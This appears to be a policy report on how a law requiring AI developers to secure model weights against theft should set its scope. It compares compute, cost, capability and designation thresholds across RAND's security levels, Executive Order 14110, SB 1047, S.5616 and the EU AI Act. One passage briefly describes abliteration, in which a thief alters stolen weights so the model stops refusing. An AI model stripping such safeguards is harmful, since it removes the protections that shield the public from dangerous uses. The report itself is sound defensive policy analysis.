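# Which AI Developers and Models a Frontier Security Mandate Should Cover

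## What a security mandate protects and how its scope can be set

A frontier security mandate is a legal duty on the developers of the most capable AI models to protect those models against theft or tampering. U.S. legislators have started to write such duties into bills and state laws. Each must state which developers and models it covers, and drafters have tried tests based on the computation used to train a model, the developer's revenue, its research spending, and the dangerous abilities testers find in the finished model. The merits of each test depend on what a thief could take and who might try to take it.

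### Model weights and theft

A modern AI model, such as the one behind a chatbot, is mostly a very long list of numbers called weights. During training, the developer's computers adjust the weights repeatedly as the model processes enormous amounts of text and other data.

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the US research organisation RAND, explains why a thief would want a model's weights more than anything else its developer owns. The weights condense the expensive parts of building a model, which are the computing power, the data and the engineers' improvements to the method. RAND cites estimates of $78 million for training OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief who takes the weights avoids that expense and needs only the computing power to run the model and its architecture, the layout into which the weights fit. RAND put the computing power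 at less than half a US cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words), and the structure of the weights may itself reveal the architecture.

Weights are also easier to guard than a developer's other secrets. An engineer can memorize an architecture and leave with it, and much training data comes from public sources. The weights of a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable of its time, fill terabytes, and most work with the model does not require unrestricted access to all of them. A developer can therefore keep them on a few machines and watch for large transfers. These measures do not prevent distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on a stronger model's answers and gains some of the stronger model's ability without obtaining its weights.

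The theft of a model's weights cannot be undone. Copying the file leaves the original in place, so the developer may not notice, and once the thief shares the copy, no one can establish how many others exist. By 2024, RAND had counted at least one irreversible leak, and arguably two, of a model that was among the most capable of its time. It cited press reports of leaks involving a Meta model in March 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral in January 2024.

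Someone who steals a model's weights also escapes the developer's safeguards. As long as a model runs only on the developer's servers, the company can refuse dangerous requests, monitor customers' use and close their accounts. Anthropic banned accounts after it found uses of its Claude models that could have supported the development of biological weapons, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. A thief can run the model on their own hardware, where the developer has none of these controls, and can alter the weights so that the model stops refusing, a procedure known as abliteration. CBS News describes the same problem for open-weight models, which developers publish for anyone to download, and quotes the cybersecurity professor Justin Cappos, who calls the safeguards on such models "effectively meaningless".

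### RAND's five security levels

RAND sorted attackers by skill and resources and defined a security level (SL) for each group. A system at a given level can probably stop the corresponding group and all weaker ones.

- SL1 stops amateurs: hobbyist hackers and untargeted mass attacks.
- SL2 stops most professionals who take opportunities as they find them, including capable groups that spend only moderate effort on the target.
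- SL3 stops cybercrime syndicates, industrial spies and insiders such as disgruntled employees.
- SL4 stops most standard operations by leading state-sponsored hacking groups and intelligence agencies.
- SL5 stops most of the handful of operations to which the world's most capable states give top priority.

SL3 requires two independent layers of defence, SL4 requires four and SL5 requires eight. At SL5 the developer must also keep the weights, except those in production use, on a network with no outside connection. RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5 and that a company would probably need help from national security agencies to do so.

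Companies do not publish where they stand on this scale. *Security*, a talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, gives one speaker's guess that, on average, frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, with perhaps a few starting on SL4. SL3 is the first level to address insiders, who are a current concern. In October 2026 US authorities charged an OpenAI engineer with hiding a recording device in an executive conference room, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years*. The charge is unproven and concerns conversations, not weights, but former employees told the newspaper that anyone with access to the company's code could see the technical details of many projects.

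RAND wrote the levels for security teams and said they are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime. A legislature that put "SL4" into a statute would still need someone to specify what an inspector should check. According to the newsletter article *Securing AI from exfiltration*, a group called the SL5 Task Force is trying to turn SL5, the highest level, into a standard that companies could adopt.

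### Describing security and having it

A security mandate requires developers to protect their weights, whereas a disclosure law requires them only to publish an account of how they do so, and a truthful account of weak protection satisfies it. Illinois has moved towards a security mandate. Nee reports in *Addressing emerging AI security requirements in new laws through AI model weights* that the state's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, in force from January 2027, obliges large frontier developers to adopt safeguards against the theft of weights, tampering with them and unauthorised access to them. Such a duty can still leave open how strong the safeguards must be, and a law would go further if it named the attacker they must stop. Some proposals fall well short of both kinds of law. According to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Bill Would Task NIST With AI Cyber Defense Standards*, a House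 bill of October 2026 would have the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) write voluntary standards against distillation.

Whom to cover matters more for a security mandate than for a disclosure law, because wrongly including or excluding a firm does more harm. A firm needlessly covered by a disclosure law loses the time it takes to write a document, while one required to defend against foreign intelligence services must restrict who works with its models and how. The experts RAND interviewed disagreed most about the SL4 and SL5 measures that would reduce productivity and collaboration.

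Missing a firm also matters more under a security mandate than under a transparency mandate. If one developer in ten fails to publish its plans, the public can still read the other nine. But if one in ten leaves a dangerous model unguarded, a thief will target that model, and the other nine developers' spending on security achieves little. RAND makes the same point about a single company, whose otherwise comprehensive security fails if a less secure copy of the weights exists somewhere. Across companies, the argument holds only to the extent that their models are comparable. If the unguarded model is much weaker than the best ones, guarding the best ones still keeps their additional capabilities from the thief.

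### Over-inclusion and under-inclusion

A rule about scope can be over-inclusive, covering developers who pose little risk, or under-inclusive, missing developers who pose a serious one. Imagine ten developers, A to J, with one model each. The models of A, B and H could do serious harm if stolen, but the legislature does not know this. It uses a compute threshold, covering every model trained with at least a certain number of FLOP (arithmetic operations on a computer). A's model took 5 × 10^26 FLOP, B's 2 × 10^26, C's 1.5 × 10^26, D's 1.2 × 10^26, E's 6 × 10^25, F's 5 × 10^25, G's 4 × 10^25, H's 3 × 10^25, I's 10^25 and J's 5 × 10^24.

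| Threshold (FLOP) | Developers covered | Covered needlessly | Dangerous but missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 10^26 | A, B | none | H |
| 10^26 | A to D | C, D | H |
| 3 × 10^25 | A to H | C, D, E, F, G | none |

No threshold sorts these ten correctly, because H reached a dangerous ability with less computation than five developers of harmless models used. If the duty is to publish a document, the legislature can pick the lowest threshold and accept five needless documents. But an SL4 duty at the same threshold would make five firms build defences against foreign states for models few states would want. The legislature could instead leave the threshold at 10^26 and let a regulator add H by name, which is called designation, though this works only if the regulator finds out about H in time.

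### Proxies and the four families of threshold

The problem with H is that it relies on a proxy. In law, a proxy is a fact that officials can easily establish and use in place of the one that matters. A minimum driving age, for example, is a proxy for driving competence. Age is easy to check, but some people below the minimum can drive competently and some above it cannot. The Institute for Law & AI points out in *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* that compute is a proxy for a model's capability, which is itself a proxy for risk. Each step adds its own errors, so a rule based on compute can easily stray from its purpose.

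The drift worsens over time. US export controls of the 1990s defined a supercomputer by the number of theoretical operations it could perform per second. Ordinary computers soon passed that threshold, and the Clinton administration had to raise it repeatedly. Eventually the measure itself became obsolete, which left the controls weak for several years. Compute thresholds for AI face a similar problem in the opposite direction. As algorithms become more efficient, a given amount of compute produces more capability, so dangerous models appear below a threshold they would once have far exceeded. Changing a number in a statute requires the legislature to pass another statute. An agency can change its own rule faster, but the usual federal procedure still takes from several months to several years, according to the same paper.

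*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom requested, sets out alternatives to compute thresholds. It sorts thresholds into four types and pairs each with a familiar rule from another field.

| Family | What it measures | Example for AI | Rule of the same kind elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer-level (entity-based) | The company | Number of employees, or revenue | US firms with at most 10 employees are exempt from some workplace injury records |
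| Cost-level | The resources spent on a model | Training compute | US clean-air permits for plants that emit 100 or 250 tons of a pollutant a year |
| Model-level | The finished model | Score on a test of finding software vulnerabilities | US limit of 100 parts per million of lead in children's products |
| Impact-level | The use people make of the model | Number of commercial users | Stricter EU duties for online platforms with 45 million monthly users |

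Bommasani and colleagues advise legislators to start with the law's purpose. If the law aims to prevent misuse of dangerous abilities, it should sort developers by how their models perform in tests of those abilities. A security mandate has that aim, so the model-level family fits it best. Impact fits it worst, since a thief can steal a model that has no users.

Bommasani and colleagues conclude that legislators should not use compute alone. They grant that engineers have accepted methods for measuring it, that a developer can estimate it in advance, and that data centre operators may be able to check the figure. But models for text, images and other media use vastly different amounts, and any threshold soon becomes outdated as efficiency improves. Developers have also shifted part of their computation from training to the moment when the model answers, and distillation and synthetic training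 data complicate the accounting. Compute also doesn't measure how many people will use a model, but this matters little for a security mandate, because the danger lies in the model file itself, however many people use it. If legislators do use compute, the paper suggests it may work best as a simple first filter to pick out developers for closer scrutiny. Some reviewers of the draft called compute thresholds necessary and others wanted a firmer rejection, but everyone who commented on the point acknowledged significant flaws.

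They also find generic developer-level thresholds generally undesirable. A small company can build an influential and risky model, and they give the Chinese firm DeepSeek as an example. Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI may look small by headcount, while a rule based on company size would catch large firms in other industries that are only trying AI out. A threshold that measures only a company's AI work avoids catching those large firms, though it can still miss a small and efficient developer.

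Model-level criteria are difficult to apply because experts do not yet agree on which tests to trust, and someone must also run them. Bommasani and colleagues note that an earlier AI law in New York let companies decide for themselves whether they were covered, and few complied as a result. They were writing about thresholds for disclosure, outside assessment and incident reporting, where mistakes are easier to repair than a theft.

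### When the answer arrives

Tests of scope also differ in when they can be applied. A developer knows its revenue and headcount before it starts to train a model, and it estimates training compute when it budgets for the run. A compute threshold can also take effect during training, when the running total crosses it. Capability tests come later because they require a trained model, and user numbers are available only after release.

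A rule about releasing a model can wait until the model has been tested, but a duty to guard its weights must begin earlier, because the weights can be stolen before testing is finished. The American AI Security Act, a House bill of November 2026, would give the National Security Agency 30 days, with a possible extension of 30 more, to examine a powerful model before its developer releases it, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. If the duty to guard the weights began only with the agency's findings, then throughout training, the developer's own tests, and up to two months of review, the weights would have only whatever protection the developer chose.

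Protection also takes time to build. RAND estimated that companies could carry out most of its urgent recommendations within about a year, but that the measures needed against the most capable attackers might take around five. A developer that learns its new model needs SL4 will not reach that level within a few months.

A legislature can deal with this by presuming that a model needs protection if its planned training compute is large enough. The law then covers the model from the start of training and releases the developer from the duty if later tests find nothing dangerous. RAND similarly suggests that security measures might apply by default to potentially risky models that nobody has yet assessed. In the invented example, with the line at 10^26 FLOP, C and D would have to pay for protection in advance and could drop it if tests found nothing dangerous. H could train its model and hold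 the weights without any security duty.

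## The first US compute thresholds: Executive Order 14110, SB 1047 and a 2024 Senate bill

Three early US attempts to set a compute threshold for AI used the same main figure, 10^26 FLOP. President Joe Biden's Executive Order 14110 introduced it in October 2023. California's legislature then used it in a bill, SB 1047, and five US senators used it in a federal bill in December 2024. None of the three is in force, though later drafters have kept the number. Each text attached different conditions and duties to it, so one could cover a model that another did not.

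### How a developer counts FLOP

Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, liken training compute to the distance a car has travelled and a chip's performance to the car's speed. A developer can therefore work out the total from how fast its chips ran and for how long:

FLOP = number of chips × peak speed of each chip × utilisation × time

Utilisation is the share of their peak speed that chips reach in practice. It is below 100% because chips spend part of the time waiting for data or for one another. A developer training on 50,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP per second, at 35% utilisation would perform 1.75 × 10^19 FLOP per second and reach 10^26 FLOP after 5.7 million seconds, or about 66 days.

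Nvidia's H100, a common training chip, runs at about that speed. *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), from the AI research group Epoch AI, puts its peak at 0.99 × 10^15 FLOP per second with 16-bit numbers and twice that with less precise 8-bit numbers. It assumes utilisation of 20% to 60%. The 50,000 chips would take 116 days to reach 10^26 FLOP at 20% utilisation, but only 39 days at 60%. A developer that trained for 66 days without measuring utilisation could therefore estimate its total at anywhere from 5.7 × 10^25 to 1.7 × 10^26 FLOP, on either side of the threshold.

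The other method ignores the chips and starts from the model:

FLOP ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Parameters here are the model's weights. For every token of training text, the computer performs about two operations per parameter (a multiplication and an addition) to produce the model's prediction, and about four more to calculate how to adjust the weights. Some models use only part of their weights for each token, so the formula counts only the active ones. A model with a trillion active parameters passes 10^26 FLOP after training on about 17 trillion tokens.

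The two totals can differ because the chip method includes everything the chips did, such as work repeated after a crash, while the token method includes only the planned computation. Outsiders usually lack the inputs for either. When Epoch AI listed the models above 10^25 FLOP, it looked for candidates by their scores on public tests, and the developers of several had published too little for a direct estimate.

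### Executive Order 14110

Companies had suggested a rule of this kind before Biden issued his order on October 30, 2023. In May of that year, OpenAI's leaders proposed a threshold based on capability or on resources such as compute, and Microsoft suggested that a compute threshold might be "the best option on offer today", according to Pistillo and colleagues.

Executive Order 14110 (Federal Register, 2023) told the Secretary of Commerce to require reports from companies developing, or showing an intent to develop, "potential dual-use foundation models". The term roughly means broadly capable models that could also be used for dangerous ends. The order left the Secretary to define the technical conditions that would trigger a report. Until the Secretary did so, the duty applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if its training used mainly biological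 sequence data, such as DNA.

The biological line is a thousand times lower, and the 50,000 chips in the example would cross it in about an hour and a half. A separate line is reasonable because a model of genes or proteins might become dangerous in that narrow subject with far less training than a general chatbot needs. The lower line also covers academic groups and small biotechnology firms that no one would call frontier developers. Few of them could afford defences against foreign intelligence services, but the order did not require such defences.

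A company had to report:

- its training activities, current and planned, including the physical and digital protection of the training process against sophisticated threats;
- who owned and possessed the weights, and how the company protected them;
- the results of red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to get harmful behaviour out of a model.

The order was in effect a disclosure rule with the government as its audience.

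Owners also had to report any computing cluster in one data centre that had fast internal connections and could reach a peak of 10^20 operations per second. The 50,000 chips in the example reach half that speed, so their owner could have trained a covered model in 66 days without owning a reportable cluster.

The order told Commerce to update the conditions regularly after consulting other departments, which it could do without a new statute. A president can also revoke an executive order without Congress, and Donald Trump revoked this one through Executive Order 14148 on January 20, 2025, the day he took office.

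### California's SB 1047

State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024 with a compute threshold of 10^26 operations. The version that passed the legislature added a cost threshold, defining a covered model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of more than $100 million, according to the text in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws (*Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, 2024). The developer would estimate the cost from the average market price of cloud computing when training began.

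The cost condition would have exempted cheap projects, but it would also have raised the compute threshold over time. The chips in the example need about 79 million chip-hours to reach 10^26 FLOP. If a chip rents for $2 an hour, the run costs $159 million and the model is covered. If the rent falls to $1.25, the same run costs $99 million and the model is not covered. Epoch AI projects that the computing power a dollar buys will grow about 1.3 times a year. If rents follow, $100 million would buy 3.7 times as much training after five years, and the dollar figure itself was to rise with inflation. The cost condition alone would soon have determined which models were covered, and the compute needed to meet it would have risen every year without any decision by an official.

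The $100 million condition keeps the number of covered developers down, but it suits a security mandate less well, because a model that costs less than that only because chips have become cheaper is no safer than the same model trained a year earlier. California's Government Operations Agency could not have corrected this, since the bill would have let it reset the compute figure from January 2027 but not the $100 million condition.

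SB 1047 had a separate rule for fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on additional data. A fine-tuned version of a covered model also became a covered model if the extra training took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. Whoever did that training became a developer with full duties. An earlier version of the bill set only the compute figure, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly, so the added cost condition protected firms that adapt other companies' models on modest budgets.

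Below that line, the bill treated modified copies as "covered model derivatives", and the original developer had to protect those it controlled. The final wording seems to leave a gap. It lists unmodified copies, copies changed by means other than fine-tuning, and copies whose fine-tuning stayed within the compute limit but cost more than $10 million. Read literally, it omits a copy fine-tuned for $1 million, and companies commonly fine-tune a model before offering it to the public. A court might have closed the gap by reasoning that the fine-tuned copy had still taken more than 10^26 operations in total to train.

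SB 1047's security duties were stricter than anything in Biden's order. Before starting to train a covered model, a developer would have needed reasonable administrative, technical and physical protections against unauthorised access, misuse and unsafe modification. These would have had to suit the model's risks, including the risk from "advanced persistent threats or other sophisticated actors". An advanced persistent threat is a well-resourced attacker, typically a state's hacking unit, that tries to get into an organisation and stay there. RAND's two highest security levels address such attackers. The developer would also have needed the ability to shut the model down completely, and from 2026 it would have had to hire an outside auditor every year. It would have had to report safety incidents, including theft of the weights, within 72 hours.

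The timing suits the problem of theft well, since the duty began before there was anything to steal. The required level of protection was less clear, because the terms "reasonable" and "appropriate" would have left the developer, the auditor and eventually a court to decide what was enough.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024. He objected in his veto message that size is a poor guide to danger, since a smaller model can be as dangerous as the large ones the bill covered. Baker Botts' *California's New Regulations for Developers of Frontier AI Models* (2025), a law firm's note on a later Californian statute, attributes the veto to the burden on developers. No change to the threshold could have met both objections, because lowering it to cover more small models would also have burdened more firms.

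SB 1047 partly addressed the complaint about size. Size determined only which developers the bill covered, and the protection required then had to match the risk, so the developer of a large but harmless model would have had to do less. But the bill required no protection for a dangerous model that fell below either the compute or the cost threshold, and it gave officials no power to designate one.

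### The Senate bill of December 2024

On December 19, 2024, Senator Mitt Romney and four colleagues from both parties introduced S.5616, the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (U.S. Senate, 2024). The bill would have created an office in the Department of Commerce to review powerful models before release, but it lapsed when that Congress ended two weeks later.

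To count as a covered frontier model, a model had to meet all of these conditions:

- more than 10^26 operations of training in total;
- either broad, general-purpose ability, or a design meant to produce outputs about biology, chemistry, radioactive materials, nuclear development or cyber capabilities;
- availability to users in the United States.

The bill would have applied its threshold of 10^26 operations even to models specialised in one of its listed dangerous subjects, such as biology. The executive order set a lower threshold for biological models, so it covered a protein model trained with 10^24 operations, which the bill would not have covered.

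The condition about American users suits the bill's main purpose of reviewing models before release, but it suits a security mandate poorly because a thief can take the weights before any customer can use the model. The bill's definition of a developer included anyone taking steps to start training a covered model, which suggests that the drafters meant the bill to apply before release. However, it is unclear whether a model that no customer can use would have counted as "accessible to users in the United States."

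To address theft, section 7 told the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the federal body for civilian cyber defence, to work with the National Security Agency, NIST and the new office to develop or identify standards for safeguarding "model weights and other sensitive information". Section 8 obliged covered developers to implement the standards and report on their compliance, and section 9 set fines of up to $1 million a day for non-compliance. The bill would therefore have imposed a real security mandate, which the executive order did not. Unlike SB 1047, it let security agencies decide how strong the protections had to be, and they could have written standards specific enough for an inspector to check. But section 7 set no deadline, and the agencies could have chosen a weak standard.

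The bill also defined the covered developer more broadly than California did, as anyone who "develops, trains, pre-trains or fine-tunes" a covered model. It set no minimum amount of fine-tuning, so a start-up that spent $50,000 adapting a downloaded model would have had to meet the same standards as the company that spent hundreds of millions training it. The Secretary of Commerce would have sent Congress recommendations for updating the definition at least every two years, based on the chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber risks of newer models. Congress would have had to pass a law to adopt them.

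Four invented cases bring out the differences.

| Case | Executive Order 14110 | SB 1047 | S.5616 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General model on sale in the US, 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, $80 million of compute | Covered | Not covered | Covered |
| Protein model, 10^24 FLOP | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| General model used only inside the company, 3 × 10^26 FLOP, $300 million | Covered | Covered | Doubtful |
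| Small firm that fine-tunes a covered model for $50,000 | Unclear | Not covered | Covered |

### Which work counts towards the total

All three thresholds refer to the computing power used to train a model, but their wording does not settle which work that includes. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) proposes rules for this, starting from the principle that a developer should count all the technical work it did to produce the model, including work not directly reflected in the final weights.

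Suppose a developer uses 6 × 10^25 FLOP for a model's final training run, 3 × 10^25 for a larger teacher model from which it distils the final one, and 3 × 10^25 for versions it discarded. Casper and colleagues' rules count all three, so the total is 1.2 × 10^26 and the model exceeds the threshold. Without the discarded versions, the total would be 9 × 10^25 and the developer would have no obligations.

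The Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI companies, has published guidelines that leave discarded branches and computation the developer had to repeat out of the compute count. Casper and colleagues regard this as a loophole, because a developer could label much of its work as abandoned experiments. The exclusion has some merit if compute stands in for what a thief would gain, since a failed version that nobody kept adds little to the stolen file. But developers often train several versions and keep the best, in which case the discarded versions helped produce the one they kept. A regulator could hardly tell the two situations apart without detailed records, which favours counting everything.

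Distillation is the clearer case, since the student model gets much of its ability from the teacher. Casper and colleagues cite DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model whose developer reported direct costs of under $6 million. They say this figure left out the cost of its teacher, DeepSeek-R1. But Epoch AI treats R1 as a further-trained version of V3, so it can be hard for outsiders to tell even which costs belong to which model.

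Casper and colleagues would not count the compute used to create resources that others have published for free, such as an open-weight model that a developer downloads and builds on. Tracing that compute is often impossible, and anyone can already obtain the capabilities these resources contain. The exclusion makes sense for a security mandate, because a thief gains only what the developer added. However, regulators may want to count a resource that the developer itself published recently, for instance in the six months before the project began. Otherwise a company could train most of a model, publish that part, and restart its count from zero. Casper and colleagues also accept that modest further training of a very capable model can change its abilities substantially, and note that a second threshold like SB 1047's fine-tuning rule is one way to deal with this.

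They would exempt work done only to reduce risks, such as training a model to refuse criminal requests, so that the rule doesn't discourage that work. The developer would have to justify each exemption in an auditable, itemised report.

They want cost and compute to work as separate triggers, so that passing either threshold brings a developer under the law, whereas California's SB 1047 required both. A developer can raise one without raising the other much, because data written by people costs a lot of money but uses no compute, while data generated by machines is cheap but takes a lot of compute. When a law requires both, a developer can escape it by keeping just one figure low. Separate triggers prevent this, although they also cover more firms.

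### Self-reported figures

Pistillo and colleagues say one advantage of compute as a legal test is that it can be verified after training. So far, no government has done this independently. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a survey of 20 technical ways to monitor or limit computing, finds that the EU, the US and the UK have all relied on developers' own figures. None of them has its own way to check whether those figures are accurate or whether a developer has declared all its training runs.

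SB 1047's outside audits would not have solved this, because they applied only to developers of covered models. A company that calculated its training compute at 9 × 10^25 operations would not have needed an auditor. S.5616 allowed the new office to check whether developers had implemented the security standards, but that check also came after coverage had been decided.

Cloud companies already log how many chips a customer uses and for how long. These records could support a check, and Ansari rates them as usable now, but they do not cover developers who own their data centres or who divide a run between several providers. The executive order would have made some use of such information by having Commerce propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report large training runs by foreign customers. Software can also recognise AI training from patterns of power and network use, with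 95% accuracy in one set of tests, but nobody has systematically tested it on customers trying to disguise their work. Meters built into the chips would be more reliable, but Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop them and that wide deployment would take another four years.

In the meantime, a law can heavily penalize false reporting and protect employees who reveal it. It can also set the threshold below the level of compute that worries the legislature. This leaves a margin for errors and understated compute, but it covers more developers.

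### How many models will pass 10^26

A fixed compute threshold covers more models each year because developers keep training larger ones. Baker Botts repeats a forecast of around 30 models above 10^26 FLOP by 2027 and more than 200 by the beginning of 2030. Epoch AI's May 2025 report gives the same figures and identifies Grok-3, which xAI released in February 2025, as the first model in its data above that threshold.

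Epoch AI first projected the size of the largest training run in each future year from spending on hardware, the computing power that a dollar buys, and the length of the run. It then assumed that the compute of other models would be spread out below the largest much as it had been since 2010, and counted how many would pass 10^26. The main forecast extends past trends, with the compute of the largest run growing by a factor of 4.6 each year. In two other scenarios, investment levels off or booms.

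| Scenario | Models above 10^26 FLOP by 2027 | By 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative | about 10 | 61 |
| Median | about 30 | 235 |
| Aggressive | about 80 | 528 |

The range is wide, but even the conservative scenario ends with about 60 models. Raising the threshold tenfold, to 10^27, delays the rise in the count by only about a year, and the count still passes 100 by 2030.

These numbers leave out some models relevant to a security mandate. Epoch AI counts only publicly known models that meet its standard of notability, so it omits models that companies keep for internal use. It also counts a model and its fine-tuned versions once. On the other hand, the number of models overstates the number of firms, since one company may train a dozen of them. Much of the cost of security is incurred once per company, because a company can use the same guarded network and vetted staff for all its models.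 A forecast of the number of developers, which Epoch AI leaves for future work, would therefore be more useful for a security mandate.

A legislature can avoid a growing count of covered models by making the threshold relative, for example by covering any model trained with at least a tenth of the compute of the largest model so far. Epoch AI uses the same cut-off to describe models near the frontier. Its median scenario has about 11 of these released in 2030, compared with 3 in the conservative scenario and 56 in the aggressive one. These counts are for a single year, while the 235 models above 10^26 accumulate over several, so the gap between 11 and 235 is smaller than it looks. Still, a relative threshold would keep the number of newly covered models fairly steady, and it would need no amendments as training runs grow.

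A serious drawback of a relative threshold is that the duty to guard a model could end while the model was still dangerous. Suppose the threshold were a tenth of the compute used to train the largest model. If that model took 2 × 10^27 FLOP, the threshold would be 2 × 10^26, and a model trained with 5 × 10^26 would be covered. If the largest run a year later were 4.6 times bigger, the threshold would rise to 9.2 × 10^26 and the smaller model would no longer be covered, though any ability it had to help someone build a biological weapon would remain. Protecting it would matter less only if models of similar ability had become freely available in the meantime, which can't be determined from training compute.

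A developer planning a training run would also need to know the size of the world's largest model, which a rival may not have disclosed. A single enormous run by one company could release all the others from their duties. A legislature could address part of this by letting the threshold for new models rise with the frontier while keeping older models covered until tests show that a thief would gain little from them. The number of covered models would then grow again, though many of the added models would belong to developers that already have defences in place.

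## The EU AI Act: a lower compute threshold with designation and rebuttal

The European Union's AI Act sets its main compute threshold at 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of the figure in the three American texts. The Act took effect in stages from August 2024, and its rules for the most advanced models have applied since August 2025. A developer whose model exceeds the threshold can argue that these rules should not cover that model, and the European Commission, the EU's executive body, can extend them to a model below the threshold.

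### Which models the threshold applies to

The strictest rules apply to "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". A model must be general-purpose, meaning that it can competently do a wide range of distinct tasks, before its compute can place it in this category. Under a rough test in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model is general-purpose if it took more than 10^23 FLOP to train and can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. A model that passes but does only one thing, such as transcribing speech, still does not count. The guidelines do not bind developers or courts, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

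This first step excludes some models that policymakers might want a security mandate to cover. A model that only designs proteins would probably fall outside the Act however much compute its developer used, whereas Biden's executive order set a special low compute threshold for such models. The Commission could not designate the protein model either, because it can designate only general-purpose models.

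According to the official text on the European Commission's *Article 51* page, a general-purpose model counts as having systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities" or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that equal or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models, and it presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP in total. Officials accept a legal presumption unless someone shows them otherwise, so the legal test is capability, and compute is evidence of it. In practice, classification depends almost entirely on compute, because the Commission had adopted no benchmarks of its own when it issued its guidelines, which left compute as the only automatic trigger.

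### Notification and rebuttal

According to the European Commission's *Article 52* page, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks after its model passes the threshold or after it learns that the model will. Under the guidelines, developers are to estimate the total compute before the main training run starts, since they reserve computing power in advance. The notice gives the estimate to two significant figures and explains how the developer reached it. If the first estimate falls below the threshold, the developer must keep tracking its compute use.

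The 50,000 chips in the earlier example would pass 10^25 FLOP in under seven days. Without the early estimate, the two weeks would start only then, and training could run for about three weeks before the Commission heard of the model.

When it notifies the Commission, a developer may argue that its model, exceptionally, presents no systemic risk. The developer bears the burden of proof and should supply benchmark results, or forecasts of them if the model is still in training. The Commission also considers how far the model's training compute exceeds the threshold. A developer whose model scores well below the leaders has a plausible case at 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP but a much harder one at 2 × 10^26.

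The European Commission does not let developers escape classification by pointing to safety measures they have taken or plan to take. This suits a security mandate, since someone who stole a model could remove many of those measures.

Submitting arguments does not suspend any duties. If the Commission rejects the arguments, the duties have applied since the model passed the threshold. If it accepts them, the duties end when it informs the developer, but they can return if the facts change or turn out to have been wrong. The developer has to protect its model while it waits for an answer, and Article 52 sets no deadline for one.

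Rebuttal becomes easier as the best models improve, because under the guidelines "most advanced" does not refer to a fixed level of capability. A new model that could help someone build a biological weapon might one day count as ordinary, and its developer could rebut the presumption even though the danger had not changed. The relative compute thresholds discussed earlier have the same weakness in a worse form, since they also release older models from coverage. Under Article 52, a developer argues for rebuttal when it notifies the Commission, and the Act provides for later reassessment only of models that the Commission itself designated.

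### Designation and the Annex XIII criteria

The Commission can designate a model on its own initiative or after a formal alert from the Scientific Panel, a body of 60 independent experts, according to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*. Annex XIII of the Act lists the criteria:

- the number of parameters;
- the quality or size of the training data;
- the training compute, or signs of it such as cost, training time and energy use;
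- the kinds of input and output the model handles, such as text, images or biological sequences;
- results on benchmarks and other evaluations, including how autonomously the model works and which tools it can use;
- reach in the EU market, which the Act presumes to be high if at least 10,000 registered businesses there can use the model;
- the number of registered end-users.

The Act does not weight these criteria, and the Commission can amend the list. Evaluation results come closest to measuring what a thief would gain by stealing the model, while the two criteria on users reveal little about it.

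Of the ten invented developers in the first section, the EU threshold would automatically cover A to H. That includes H, whose dangerous model took only 3 × 10^25 FLOP, and C to G, whose models are harmless and who could try to rebut the presumption of systemic risk. J's model, at 5 × 10^24 FLOP, is below the threshold, so only designation would cover it if it turned out to be dangerous.

J would not have to notify anyone, so the Commission would have to learn about the model from public tests, the Scientific Panel or a complaint. J's duties would start on the day the Commission informed it of its designation, and a thief might already have a copy of the model by then. After six months J could ask for a reassessment, but only with new reasons. The Commission can also designate and fine a developer that passed the threshold but failed to notify it.

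### The security duty and the attacker it names

Article 55 requires the developers of systemic-risk models to evaluate them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and ensure an adequate level of cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. The Star's *AI models with systemic risks given pointers on how to comply* (2025) describes the cybersecurity duty as protection against theft and misuse. This duty makes the Act a security mandate in the sense used here, but the word "adequate" does not specify which attackers the security must withstand.

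The Commission set out the detail in a Code of Practice in July 2025. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the Code as voluntary and its Safety and Security chapter as the clearest statement so far of how the EU expects developers to secure their models. Under the chapter (European Commission, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security*, 2025), each signatory sets a "security goal" that names the attackers its defences should stop. The goal must cover insiders, outsiders who do not work for a state, and any other attackers the company expects given what its models can do now and will soon be able to do.

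On RAND's scale, the named attackers correspond roughly to SL3. State hacking groups are included only if the company expects them. Two companies with equally capable models could therefore set different security goals, and the one with the weaker goal would be the easier target. The chapter partly offsets this with a general principle that appropriate measures will often be at least state of the art.

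The chapter also exempts from the security commitment any model that is less capable than at least one model whose weights anyone can download. METR (2025), a research organisation that tests AI models, includes a similar limit in an example policy for developers. The reasoning is that a thief gains little from stealing a model when a better one is free. A relative compute threshold depends on the size of the latest training run, whereas this exemption depends on what attackers can already get.

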